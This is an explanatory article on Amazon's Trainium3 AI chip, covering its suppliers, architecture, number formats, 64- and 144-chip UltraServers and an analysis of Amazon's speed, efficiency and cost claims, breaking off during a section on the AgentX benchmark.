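# AWS Trainium3: Amazon's 3nm AI chip and its 64-chip and 144-chip UltraServers

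## What Trainium3 is and who designed it

Trainium3 is an AI accelerator, a chip built for the matrix arithmetic that AI models run on. Amazon's chip-design unit, Annapurna Labs, designed it, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometer process. Amazon previewed the chip in December 2024 and launched it a year later through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, which rents computers to customers. Amazon groups the chips into UltraServers, which connect 64 or 144 chips with fast links so they can work together on one model.

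### What an accelerator does

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in matrices. To process text, a computer multiplies those matrices by numbers that represent the text and adds up the results, many billions of times. A general-purpose processor can do this only slowly, so most of an accelerator's silicon is used for circuits that multiply and add in parallel. Trainium is an accelerator that competes with Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs.

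Chipmakers rate accelerators in petaflops. One petaflop here means 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, and a teraflop is a thousandth of that. The advertised figure is a peak that a chip would reach only if every arithmetic circuit were always busy.

Training sets a model's parameters by running data through the model, measuring the error in the output, adjusting every parameter slightly and repeating. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, and then produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, a stage called decode. The arithmetic circuits usually limit the speed of prefill, because the chip fetches the parameters once and uses them for all the prompt's tokens, whereas memory usually limits decode, because the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each new token.

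Those parameters are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the compute dies. HBM's capacity, in gigabytes, limits how large a model fits, and its bandwidth, in terabytes per second, limits how quickly the chip can read data from it. The compute dies also contain SRAM, a much smaller and faster memory.

A petaflop figure means little without its number format, and most of Amazon's headline figures are for 8-bit numbers (FP8). BF16 uses 16 bits for each number, MXFP8 uses 8 and MXFP4 uses 4. Shorter numbers need less memory and bandwidth, and a chip can often do arithmetic on them faster, but they are less precise. The MX formats recover some of the lost accuracy by giving each block of numbers a shared scale factor. In MXFP4, each block has 32 numbers.

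### Why Amazon designs its own, and the Trainium2 baseline

The most obvious reason for a cloud company to design its own chip is the price of buying one. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Nvidia's typical gross margin at about 75%, which means a chip that sells for $4 costs about $1 to make. A company that designs its own chip keeps much of the difference, but it has to pay for the design work up front, so it saves money only if it uses the chip in very large numbers, as Amazon does. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) quotes Jeff Bezos's line "your margin is my opportunity" and uses the same gap to explain why Amazon might sell its chips to outsiders.

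Another reason is control. Patel and colleagues are unimpressed by Amazon's own data-center network when it connects Nvidia GPUs, but find it far better with Trainium, where AWS controls all the hardware and software. They say Amazon designs for performance per total cost of ownership, which is the full cost of buying, housing, powering and running the hardware, and that Annapurna puts more emphasis on lowering cost than on raising performance.

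Amazon got its chip design team when it bought Annapurna, then a small Israeli company, in 2015 for a reported $350 million (Erlichman, 2026, *Inside the lab where Amazon is taking on Nvidia*). The unit now designs Trainium, Graviton general-purpose processors and the Nitro chips that run the cloud's internal infrastructure. By June 2026, Amazon's custom chips were bringing in more than $20 billion a year.

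Amazon measures Trainium3 against Trainium2. The main Trainium2 figures come from Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 Instances Now Generally Available* (2024) and Tom's Hardware's *AWS building ExaFLOPS-class supercomputer for AI* (2024). The per-chip bandwidth is the UltraServer's bandwidth divided by 64.

| Trainium2 | Peak FP8 petaflops | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One chip | 1.3 | 96 GB | about 2.9 TB/s |
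| 16-chip server | 20.8 | 1.5 TB | 46 TB/s |
| 64-chip UltraServer | 83.2 | 6 TB | 185 TB/s |

Decode speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth. A model with 50 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 50 GB. One Trainium2 chip needs about 17 milliseconds to read the model once from HBM, but under 0.1 milliseconds at peak rate to do the arithmetic for one token, which is roughly two operations per parameter. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits would sit idle almost all the time. This is why operators serve many users in one batch and why memory bandwidth gets as much attention as petaflops.

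### From preview to production

Amazon unveiled Trainium3 on December 3, 2024, at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference. It described Trainium3 as the first AWS chip made on a 3-nanometer process and promised the first machines for late 2025. Amazon expected Trainium3 UltraServers to be four times as fast as Trainium2 UltraServers. It expected the chip itself to have twice the performance of Trainium2 and 40% better energy efficiency, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS unveils next-gen Trainium3 custom AI chips and cloud Trainium2 instances* (2024).

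The two forecasts are consistent only if the new UltraServer had about twice as many chips. Tom's Hardware instead calculated that a fourfold gain with 64 chips would mean 5.2 petaflops per chip. The larger UltraServer that Amazon launched has 144 chips.

Amazon launched Trainium3 at the next re:Invent on December 2, 2025, the date of The Letter Two's *AWS Makes Trainium3 and Trainium3 UltraServers Generally Available* (2025). Amazon rated the 144-chip UltraServer at a peak of 362 FP8 petaflops and advertised up to 4.4 times the compute of its predecessor.

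Two weeks later, on December 17, chief executive Andy Jassy put Peter DeSantis in charge of a new group that combines Amazon's largest AI models, its chip design and its quantum computing research, as Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025) reported. DeSantis had led the 2015 purchase of Annapurna and already managed the team, Jassy noted in a memo that Amazon published. DeSantis now reports directly to Jassy, which Xie and colleagues take to mean that Annapurna has its own profit and loss account outside AWS. They attribute Amazon's plan to sell Trainium3 outside its cloud to the reorganization.

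Trainium3 became generally available before it shipped in large numbers, so any judgment of its first months rests on a small installed base. In June 2026, *AWS Trainium 3 ramp set to boost Taiwan suppliers* (Lee, 2026) reported, citing supply-chain sources, that Trainium3 servers were moving into volume production and that shipments might still be climbing in early 2027. TrendForce's *Alchip Says Key Customer's AI Chip Enters Mass Production in May* had forecast that the increase would begin in the second quarter of 2026 and become clearer in the second half, as the software matured and system testing advanced.

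### Who does which part of the work

Trainium3 is the work of several companies, though it is called Amazon's chip. Amazon named none of the suppliers in its announcements of the chip, so most of what follows relies on Patel and colleagues.

Annapurna did the front-end design. In this stage, engineers decide what the chip will compute, how its cores and memories fit together, and how its logic behaves, then test that logic in simulation. They produce a precise description of the circuits, but not a physical layout.

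Annapurna licensed Trainium3's SerDes circuits from Synopsys, a company that sells design software and ready-made circuit blocks. A SerDes (serializer/deserializer) converts data carried on many parallel wires inside the chip into a very fast stream on a few wires outside it, and converts it back at the other end. Trainium3 needs many of these circuits because every chip constantly exchanges data with its neighbors. They are hard to design well, and licensing a design that already follows an industry standard (here PCIe) saves time.

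Alchip, a Taiwanese design company, did the back-end or physical design, which turns the chip's logical description into a geometric layout. Engineers place billions of transistors, route the wires between them, and check that signals arrive on time and that the chip won't overheat. Alchip also designed the package, which holds and connects the compute dies and HBM stacks. However, Patel and colleagues also report that Annapurna kept much of the critical physical design in house.

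TSMC then manufactures the chip at its plants in Taiwan, according to Erlichman, who visited Annapurna's lab in Austin. Patel and colleagues report that it uses TSMC's N3P process, a refinement of the earlier N3E; Trainium2 used the older N5. "3-nanometer" is the name of a generation of technology, but the tightest wires on N3P repeat every 20-odd nanometers. Compared with N3E, N3P gives about 5% more speed at the same leakage (current that escapes when a transistor is off), or 5 to 10% less power at the same speed, plus roughly 4% more density. These gains are small, and most of the benefit over Trainium2's process comes from the move to the 3-nanometer generation as a whole. In December 2025, N3P's defect rate was falling more slowly than expected, and some chip designers were revising their designs or waiting for TSMC to improve the process.

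Trainium3 has two sets of masks, the patterned plates that a factory shines light through to print a chip. Alchip owns one set, code-named Anita, and buys the components from TSMC before supplying Amazon. Annapurna owns the other, Mariana, and buys the components directly. Alchip did a similar amount of design work on both but should earn less revenue from Mariana, which accounts for most of the volume. Alchip's sales are therefore a poor gauge of how many Trainium3 chips exist. Patel and colleagues give no explicit reason for having two sets, but they stress how hard Amazon pushes its suppliers on cost, and buying directly removes a middleman from most of the purchases.

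### How Marvell lost the job, and who disputes it

Marvell, an American chip company, designed Trainium2. Patel and colleagues report that Marvell then competed with Alchip for Trainium3 and lost. Marvell proposed putting the input and output circuits on a chiplet, a separate small die, while the version Amazon chose keeps them on the same die as the compute. The analysts attribute the loss more to Marvell's record than to its proposal. They write that Trainium2 had taken far too long and that Marvell struggled with the interposer, the thin wiring layer that connects the dies in the package, until Alchip helped.

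The claim reached investors within days. According to Barchart's *Marvell's CEO Says the Company Didn't Lose Any Orders*, Cody Acree of the brokerage Benchmark downgraded Marvell's shares on December 8, 2025, saying he had "a high degree of conviction" that Marvell had lost both Trainium3 and Trainium4 to Alchip. The shares fell about 9%. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan disagreed, arguing that Marvell's purchase of Celestial AI gave the company technology that Amazon would need for future chips, according to Sherwood News' *Marvell sinks after Benchmark cuts company*.

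Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, denied it on CNBC. "We didn't lose any business," he said, according to Tiger Newspress' *Marvell Technology Rebounds 2.5%* (2025). He also said that nothing had changed "from Tuesday to Friday", meaning between Marvell's earnings report and the news stories that followed. If Amazon had picked Alchip for Trainium3 long before that week, Marvell would have lost nothing during it, and Murphy's denial and the SemiAnalysis account could both be true.

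Alchip's statements suggest that Amazon is a customer for its 3-nanometer AI accelerators, but don't name it. In May 2026 Alchip's chief executive, Johnny Shen, told reporters that "we have won back this important customer", and the company planned to increase production of the accelerators for that North American customer from June. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the customer was probably Amazon, which had bought 557,325 new Alchip shares that month for about $75 million. Alchip (2026) also attributes its expected growth to 3-nanometer accelerators for North America without naming the buyer.

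Alchip's accounts also fit the story. Revenue fell from $1.6 billion in 2024 to $992 million in 2025, which Shen called a "hiccup" when Alchip published the results. Over the same period, the largest customer's share of revenue dropped from 60% to 18%, so its spending fell from nearly $1 billion to about $180 million. A customer that bought a Marvell-designed chip in 2025 and then switched to an Alchip-designed one would cause this kind of dip. The evidence is circumstantial but consistent. Alchip's role in Trainium3 looks very likely, although neither Amazon nor Alchip confirms it in these statements. SemiAnalysis is the only source for why Marvell lost.

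### Shares as a rebate

Amazon also lowers the cost of its parts by taking warrants from some of its suppliers. A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price, and these warrants vest, or become usable, as Amazon's purchases pass agreed amounts. If the supplier's shares trade above the fixed price, Amazon can gain the difference, which offsets part of what it paid for the parts. Amazon has also taken warrants in companies outside the chip industry, and Idris's *How Amazon's Equity-for-Spending Deals Have Evolved* lists Rivian, Hawaiian Airlines and Kohl's among them.

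Credo, which makes copper cables with signal-boosting electronics in their ends, issued Amazon a warrant in December 2021, as Credo's *Exhibit 10.17* (2021) records. edgar.tools' *Revenue Recognition* reproduces the terms. Amazon could buy up to 4.1 million shares at $10.74 each, vesting as it paid Credo up to $201 million. Credo valued the warrant at $4.65 a share at the time, or about $19 million, which amounted to a discount of roughly 9.5%. Credo's share price then soared. At any price above about $60, the warrant is worth more than the $201 million, and Patel and colleagues concluded that Credo had in effect paid Amazon to take its cables.

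Astera Labs supplies the switches that route data between Trainium3 chips and the retimers that clean up fading signals. Its older warrants let Amazon buy shares at a fixed price of $20.34, and Patel and colleagues estimated that those vested by September 2025 amounted to a discount of about 23%. Astera Labs' *Form 8-K* (2026) describes a newer warrant, agreed in February 2026, that lets Amazon buy up to 3,262,299 shares at $142.82 and vests over as much as $6.5 billion of purchases. Astera Labs (2026) valued it at $280.0 million, or 4.3% of that spending, a much smaller discount than the older warrants gave. Astera's shares would have to reach about $600 for the new warrant to match the 23% discount.

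Both suppliers book the warrants as a reduction of revenue, as they would a price cut, but only at their value on the day of the grant. Any later gain from a rising share price goes to Amazon and never appears as a discount in the suppliers' accounts. Amazon does not have to pass that gain on to the customers who rent the chips. As of March 31, 2026, Amazon had not exercised any of its Astera warrants, and their final value to Amazon still depended on Astera's share price.

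## How the chip and its two UltraServers work, and which suits which job

A Trainium3 chip has eight processing cores, which Amazon calls NeuronCores. Nvidia and AMD build their GPUs from many more, smaller cores. Patel and colleagues think a few large cores usually suit language models better, because they have less control overhead.

Each NeuronCore contains four compute engines. The tensor engine multiplies matrices, which accounts for more than 80% of the arithmetic and power in a modern language model. The vector and scalar engines do the smaller calculations between multiplications. The GpSimd engine runs ordinary C++ code, so programmers can use it for operations that the other three don't support.

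### One matrix multiplication, step by step

The model's parameters, also called weights, start in HBM. The chip's 128 DMA engines, circuits that copy data while the compute engines do other work, copy a block of weights into SBUF, the core's 32 MiB of SRAM, according to AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*. (NKI, the Neuron Kernel Interface, is Amazon's language for writing low-level Trainium code.) Software controls which data stays in SBUF, as AWS's *NeuronCore-v3 Architecture* explains for the Trainium2 version of the core. In a general-purpose processor, the hardware manages fast memory automatically. A good program fetches the next block while the core multiplies the current one, so that the tensor engine doesn't sit idle.

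The tensor engine is a systolic array, a grid of 128 by 128 small multipliers that pass data along in step. One instruction loads a block of weights into the grid, and each multiplier stores part of the block. Another instruction streams the numbers that represent the text across the grid. Each multiplier multiplies the passing number by its stored weight, and the grid adds up the products.

The sums then go to PSUM, a separate 2 MiB buffer for partial sums. The core needs this buffer because a model's matrices are much larger than the grid. In BF16 the grid adds up 128 products at a time, so a sum of 8,192 products takes 64 passes, and PSUM accumulates the results. In MXFP8 each multiplier holds four weights and does four multiplications per cycle, so the same sum takes 16 passes.

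Each core's grid has 16,384 multipliers. In MXFP8, each multiplier does four multiplications and four additions per cycle, at 2.4 billion cycles a second. This gives a peak rate of 315 teraflops per core and 2.52 petaflops for the chip.

When a sum is complete, the vector and scalar engines process it. The scalar engine handles operations in which each output depends on one input, and the vector engine handles operations in which each output depends on several, such as normalization, which rescales a whole row of numbers. The vector engine can also convert BF16 results to MXFP8 for the next multiplication.

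In attention, a model weighs how much each earlier token matters to the current one. It computes a score for each pair of tokens, takes the exponential of every score and divides each result by the sum of them all. If the exponentials are slow, the tensor engine has to wait for them. Trainium3's vector engine has a new instruction that subtracts the largest score, takes the exponentials and adds them up, all at four times the rate of the scalar engine's older instruction. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia ran into the same bottleneck with its Blackwell GPUs and doubled their exponential rate in Blackwell Ultra.

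Trainium3 also has separate cores for communication with other chips. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 16 of them, while the NKI guide lists 20. Nvidia and AMD GPUs use the same cores for communication and arithmetic, and programmers have to tune how many cores each task gets. A Trainium3 chip can send data from its SRAM to another chip's SRAM without going through HBM.

Outside programmers can't easily use some of the new hardware features. The compute engines can gather scattered data in a single instruction, and the DMA engines can prioritize urgent traffic, but AWS lists both features as not yet available in NKI, its kernel programming interface.

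### What the number formats cost

AWS gives these peak rates for one chip:

| Format | Peak teraflops |
| --- | --- |
| FP32 (32-bit) | 183 |
| BF16 | 671 |
| MXFP8 | 2,517 |
| MXFP4 | 2,517 |

The chip has 144 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 4.9 TB/s. The NKI guide gives slightly lower figures of 4.7 TB/s and 79 BF16 teraflops per core, or about 630 for the chip.

Trainium3 is hardly faster in BF16 than Trainium2, which reached 667 teraflops. Patel and colleagues explain that Annapurna doubled the 8-bit rate within the same silicon area and power budget partly by leaving BF16 speed nearly unchanged. This tradeoff suits a customer like the AI company Anthropic, whose engineers can train models in MXFP8. Most other teams know how to train only in BF16, so they get about a quarter of the headline petaflops, though they still benefit from the faster memory and links.

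On Trainium3, MXFP4 has the same peak rate as MXFP8, whereas recent Nvidia and AMD GPUs do 4-bit arithmetic faster than 8-bit. An operator willing to accept slightly worse answers therefore can't use 4-bit arithmetic to speed up prefill on Trainium3. Storing the weights in 4 bits can still speed up decode, which depends on how many bytes the chip has to read. Software can read half as many bytes from HBM, then expand the weights to 8 bits on the chip before multiplying.

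Trainium3 also lacks native support for NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. In NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, which can take fractional values such as 1.5. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32, and its scale factor must be a power of two.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 9. A 4-bit number in these formats can't exceed 6, so the ideal scale factor is 1.5, and NVFP4 can store 9 exactly as 6 × 1.5. The nearest factors MXFP4 allows are 1, which cuts 9 down to 6, and 2, which rounds it to 8. Because of errors like this, developers need more elaborate methods to keep a 4-bit model accurate on Trainium3.

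Trainium3 can store NVFP4 weights but has to convert them in software, which matters more for training. In December 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that some Western labs already used NVFP4 for the forward pass of training, in which data runs through the model before any parameters change. If that practice spreads, Trainium3 will be at a disadvantage among the most advanced users.

### Why decode depends on memory bandwidth

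Amazon Ergo, whose weights Amazon published in December 2026, is a good worked example. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Xie and colleagues. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its parameters into groups called experts. For each token, a routing step picks 8 of 256 experts, and one shared expert always runs.

Suppose Ergo's weights are in an 8-bit format and the chips serve one user:

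| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the weights | 1.1 trillion × 1 byte | 1,100 GB |
| Chips needed to hold them | 1,100 GB ÷ 144 GB = 7.6 | 8 chips |
| Data read per token | 55 billion × 1 byte | 55 GB |
| Time to read it | 55 GB ÷ (8 × 4.9 TB/s) | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Time for the arithmetic | 110 billion operations ÷ (8 × 2.52 petaflops) | 0.0055 milliseconds |

Reading the weights takes about 250 times as long as the arithmetic. Even if the chips shared the reading perfectly and lost no time to communication, they could produce at most about 710 tokens a second. Doubling the bandwidth or storing the weights in 4 bits would double that limit, and 4-bit weights would also let the model fit on four chips.

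Real systems can get close to this memory limit only by using the full bandwidth. Chen, Shan and Gao's *AWS Challenger* (2026) found that Trainium3 reaches its peak HBM bandwidth even with small transfers, which Nvidia's GPUs can't do.

Users served at the same time can share each read of the model's weights, but they share less in a mixture-of-experts model because their tokens need different experts. A large batch therefore makes the chips read nearly all 1,100 GB at every step, which takes eight chips 28 milliseconds. It would take about 5,000 users for the arithmetic to last as long as the reading, and eight chips don't have enough memory left to hold 5,000 long conversations.

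The solution is to spread the experts over more chips. Sixty-four chips can read all of Ergo's weights in 3.5 milliseconds and have about 8 TB of memory left for users' conversations. But every layer then has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and collect the results, so decode speed also depends on the network between chips.

### Why switches replaced the torus

Trainium2's UltraServer had no switches. Its 64 chips formed a 4×4×4 torus, a grid whose edges wrap around, so each chip linked directly to six neighbors. A message to a distant chip had to pass through the chips in between, taking up to six steps.

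A torus works well for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The chips exchange data in fixed patterns, and a programmer can arrange for most of it to go to neighboring chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, any chip may need to send data to any other, and the destinations change with every token. Messages to distant chips then compete for the same links. Patel and colleagues write that a torus runs short of bandwidth as messages grow from 16 KB to 1 MB. Messages grow in this way as an operator serves more users at once.

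A switch forwards data between the chips connected to it, so messages don't have to pass through other chips. But switches add cost, and dense models gain little from them. Patel and colleagues expected Amazon to build most Trainium3 racks with switches and some with a torus.

### The two UltraServers

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* describes the two switched systems that customers can rent. Most of the figures below come from it, and the rack and cooling details come from Patel and colleagues.

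| | 64-chip UltraServer | 144-chip UltraServer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers | 4, with 16 chips each | 36, with 4 chips each |
| Racks | 2, with 32 chips each | 2, with 72 chips each |
| Cooling | Air | Mostly liquid |
| Peak MXFP8 petaflops | 161 | 362 |
| Peak BF16 petaflops | 43 | 97 |
| HBM capacity | 9.2 TB | 20.7 TB |
| HBM bandwidth | 314 TB/s | 706 TB/s |

Both systems use the same chip at roughly the same power per chip, but the 144-chip system packs the chips more densely. The 64-chip system puts two chips on each tray and keeps the host processors, which send work to the chips, on separate trays. The 144-chip system puts four chips and one of Amazon's Graviton4 processors on each tray. On these trays, liquid flows through metal plates on the Trainium3 chips, the processors and the switches, while fans cool smaller parts such as drives and network cards.

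Amazon can install the 64-chip system in its older, air-cooled data centers. The 144-chip system needs a building with liquid cooling, or an inefficient unit beside the rack that passes heat from the liquid to the air. Buildings with liquid cooling were scarce in December 2025, so Patel and colleagues expected most of 2026's Trainium3 chips to go into 64-chip systems. Chen and colleagues benchmarked the air-cooled system.

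The 144-chip system helps mainly with decode for very large mixture-of-experts models. Patel and colleagues estimate that 64 chips are more than enough for models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, and that 144 chips help meaningfully above 4 trillion. By that estimate, Ergo does not need the larger system.

Analysts set the threshold by judgment rather than measurement, but simple arithmetic supports it. A 4-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits would fit in 43% of the 64-chip system's memory, but reading the whole model would take about 13 milliseconds, compared with less than 6 on 144 chips.

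Prefill gains little from the larger system, because arithmetic limits its speed and both systems have the same petaflops per chip. An operator could run prefill on cheaper or older machines and send the results to a 144-chip system for decode. Amazon chose Nvidia's NIXL software for that transfer. Patel and colleagues suggest that an operator could also use Nvidia GPUs for prefill.

Large training runs need many UltraServers of either size, and the network between them is far slower than the links inside. Most chips have 25 GB/s (200 gigabits a second) of bandwidth to the outside, compared with about 1,150 GB/s in each direction within the UltraServer. Amazon expects expert teams to reduce the outside traffic through pipeline parallelism, which assigns different layers of the model to different groups of chips. According to Patel and colleagues, this makes the code painful to maintain and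 debug. A smaller team training a dense model in BF16 gains little from having 144 chips on the fast links instead of 64.

### How direct "all-to-all" is

AWS's product page, *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers*, describes the switched network as "an all-to-all fabric". Any chip can send data to any other, and the hardware forwards it automatically, but the term does not mean that every pair of chips is one hop apart. A hop is one leg of the route, either through a switch or over a direct link.

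The limit comes from the number of ports on each switch. Astera Labs' first switches have 160 lanes (pairs of wires that carry data each way) grouped into 20 ports. A 144-chip system has 18 trays per rack, so each switch can connect to only one of the four chips on every tray. Data that has to reach a chip in a different position on another tray needs extra hops. Amazon designed the racks to accept larger switches later, and Patel and colleagues worked out the longest route inside one rack for each:

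| Switch | 64-chip UltraServer | 144-chip UltraServer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 160 lanes, 20 ports | 2 hops | 3 hops |
| 320 lanes, 40 ports | 1 hop | More than 1 hop |
| UALink (a newer link standard), at least 72 ports | 1 hop | 1 hop |

Reaching a chip in the other rack can take one extra hop, so with the first switches the longest route is three hops in the 64-chip system and four in the 144-chip system. The connection between racks also has less bandwidth than the connections inside a rack. Patel and colleagues put it at less than 10% as much, but their lane counts suggest 25%, because each chip has 16 lanes to the other rack and 64 active lanes to its own rack's switches.

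Programmers can work around the narrow connection by keeping the exchange between a model's experts inside one rack and sending more predictable traffic between racks.

Amazon says the extra hops don't matter because data travels directly from SRAM to SRAM. Patel and colleagues agree that the delay is negligible compared with that on Nvidia GPUs, where such transfers start or end in HBM. Amazon advertises delays between chips of just under 10 microseconds, according to Electronic Specifier's *Key features of AWS’ new AI chip, Trainium3*. But these add up in decode, where a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer would spend up to 1.2 milliseconds per token on communication, nearly as long as eight chips need to read Ergo's active weights.

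Astera Labs announced in January 2026 that its first PCIe switches of this family were shipping in initial production volumes, and in May it described the larger, 320-lane model as "shipping today". That model went into high-volume production in the third quarter and became the company's largest product line, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Astera Labs Q3 2026* (2026).

Amazon is a major Astera customer, so new Trainium3 racks probably have the 320-lane switch, while early ones may still have the 160-lane switch. Neither company has confirmed which racks have which switch, and Amazon calls the switches in both UltraServers NeuronSwitch-v1. A customer who needs very fast decode should ask Amazon which switch a rack has, or measure the delay between chips.

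### Trainium3SR: a separate chip for decode

On December 1, 2026, Amazon announced Trainium3SR, a system that addresses the memory limit differently. It pairs Trainium3 with a new chip that keeps its data in SRAM (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Trainium3 handles prefill and the SRAM chip handles decode, so decode can read its data from on-chip memory instead of HBM.

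Amazon says Ergo generates 400 output tokens a second on Trainium3 alone, and that models of similar capacity generally run at less than half that speed. With Trainium3SR, Amazon reports peak speeds of up to 2,200 tokens a second. EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026) calls this faster setting Turbo mode.

If each weight takes 8 bits and each read of the weights produces one token, generating 2,200 tokens a second would require reading 121 TB of weights per second. That is the full HBM bandwidth of about 25 Trainium3 chips. Shorter number formats, or software that drafts several tokens and checks them together, would lower that requirement. Dotson gives no chip count for either speed, so the figures can't show what a token costs.

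SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. The eight SBUFs on a Trainium3 chip hold 256 MiB in total, so storing all of Ergo in them at 8 bits would take more than 4,000 chips. A dedicated SRAM chip should hold far more, but a large model would probably still need many of them. Trainium3SR therefore suits jobs where each user needs answers very quickly, such as interactive coding, better than jobs that need bulk output as cheaply as possible. So far Amazon offers it only in a limited preview, with more capacity due over the next few months.

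## How to check the speed, efficiency and cost claims

Amazon's main claims for Trainium3 compare a new UltraServer with an older one, and the new one has more than twice as many chips. To find the gain per chip, a buyer has to separate the improvement in the chip from the effect of the larger system.

### The 4.4-fold gain in compute

Amazon advertised the Trainium3 UltraServer as having "up to 4.4x more compute performance" than a Trainium2 UltraServer. The figure compares 362 petaflops from 144 Trainium3 chips with 83.2 petaflops from 64 Trainium2 chips, both in 8-bit formats. Each new chip is about 1.94 times as fast as an old one, and the new system has 2.25 times as many chips, which multiplies to roughly 4.4.

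Amazon's claim of "almost 4x" the memory bandwidth also matches the gain per UltraServer, not per chip. Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025) gives the figure as 3.9. The published bandwidths, 4.9 TB/s for a Trainium3 chip and 2.9 TB/s for a Trainium2 chip, imply a gain of 1.7 times per chip and 3.8 times per UltraServer. Patel and colleagues attribute the gain per chip to faster memory. Trainium2's HBM ran at 5.7 gigabits a second per pin, and Trainium3's runs at 9.6, after Amazon switched from Samsung to Hynix and Micron.

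This table compares both Trainium3 systems with the 64-chip Trainium2 UltraServer:

| | 64-chip Trainium3 UltraServer | 144-chip Trainium3 UltraServer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 1.94× | 4.4× |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.7× | 3.8× |
| HBM capacity | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| Peak BF16 arithmetic | 1.0× | 2.3× |

Patel and colleagues expected most of 2026's chips to go into 64-chip systems. If that happened, most customers who upgraded from a Trainium2 UltraServer this year got at most 1.94 times the arithmetic speed, and those who train in BF16 got no increase.

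The Trainium2 UltraServer and the 144-chip Trainium3 UltraServer each take up two racks, so the 4.4-fold figure means Amazon gets 4.4 times the peak compute from the same number of racks. That helps a company short of data-center space, but it doesn't make a rented chip any faster.

Amazon also reports that, when measured on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, Trainium3 delivers three times the throughput per chip and responds four times as fast as Trainium2 UltraServers. Neither compute nor memory bandwidth per chip has tripled, so at least a third of the improvement must come from something else. The switched network may well be one cause, because GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model and Trainium2's torus network handled those poorly. Better software could also account for some of it. Amazon gives no batch size, number format or software version, so nobody can reproduce the test from the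 announcement.

Results like this are a reason to judge chips on more than petaflops. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and chip-to-chip links as well as their arithmetic performance.

### Two energy claims that don't match

In the same announcement, Amazon said that Trainium3 UltraServers have "4x greater energy efficiency" than Trainium2 UltraServers, and that the Trainium3 chip has 40% better energy efficiency than "previous generations". It didn't define either figure, but Futuriom describes the fourfold gain as performance per watt.

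The larger number of chips can't explain the difference. Adding chips raises the power draw along with the performance, so the ratio between them stays about the same. If both claims were about peak 8-bit arithmetic per watt, they would imply very different chips. SemiAnalysis puts a Trainium2 chip at about 500 watts, which gives these estimates for Trainium3:

| Gain in peak arithmetic per watt | Implied power of one Trainium3 chip |
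| --- | --- |
| 1.4× (Amazon's chip claim) | about 690 watts |
| 1.94× (no change in power) | about 500 watts |
| 4× (Amazon's UltraServer claim) | about 240 watts |

A power figure of 240 watts per chip is hard to believe. At that level, the 72 chips in a rack would draw about 17 kilowatts, only slightly more than the 16 kilowatts drawn by 32 Trainium2 chips, which Amazon cools with air. Amazon would then have had little reason to use liquid cooling in the 144-chip system.

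The fourfold claim therefore probably measures something else, such as tokens produced per unit of energy on a model that Amazon chose. The 40% claim is at least physically plausible and matches Amazon's 2024 forecast for the chip. If Annapurna doubled the 8-bit rate within the same power budget, as Patel and colleagues report, the gain would be closer to 94%. For planning electricity use, a measured power draw is more reliable than any of these figures.

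### How AgentX tests a chip

The best outside evidence on inference comes from AgentX, an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched in August 2026. It imitates coding agents, which work in many short steps and send the whole conversation back to the model at each step. The server caches its intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so it only has to run prefill on the new ones. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the cache covers more than 95% of the input.

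SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes how the benchmark was built from 393 sessions that volunteers recorded with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. In 44% of sessions, the agent started helper agents. SemiAnalysis replaced the text with synthetic tokens but kept the lengths, timing, branching and overlap between consecutive requests.

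For each hardware setup, the software fills the cache, then replays sessions for an hour. It repeats this with different numbers of simulated users. Serving more users at once produces more tokens per chip but makes each user wait longer, so the result is a curve rather than a single score.

Because the text is synthetic, AgentX can't measure whether a model's answers are good. It also can't measure how often a small draft model, commonly used to speed up decode, would guess the next tokens correctly, so SemiAnalysis measures that rate separately and fixes it in advance.

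Trainium3 joined the benchmark on November 25, 2026. It ran GLM-5.2/5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in a 4-bit format on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) describes the machine as an UltraServer with up to 144 chips, but Chen and colleagues label it "PDS", the code name of the air-cooled 64-chip system. The benchmark compared Trainium3 with Nvidia's GB300 and B300 and AMD's MI355X.

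### How a 4% lead becomes 2.28 times per dollar

EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports both a 4% lead and up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar. These figures are consistent if the 4% refers to throughput per chip. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 chip costs $1.05 an hour to own and run, against $2.31 for a GB300. On those estimates, a GB300 costs 2.2 times as much, and 2.2 × 1.04 is about 2.28.

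The same division works at the other speeds Faisal lists. Speed here means the minimum tokens per second that 90% of users get.

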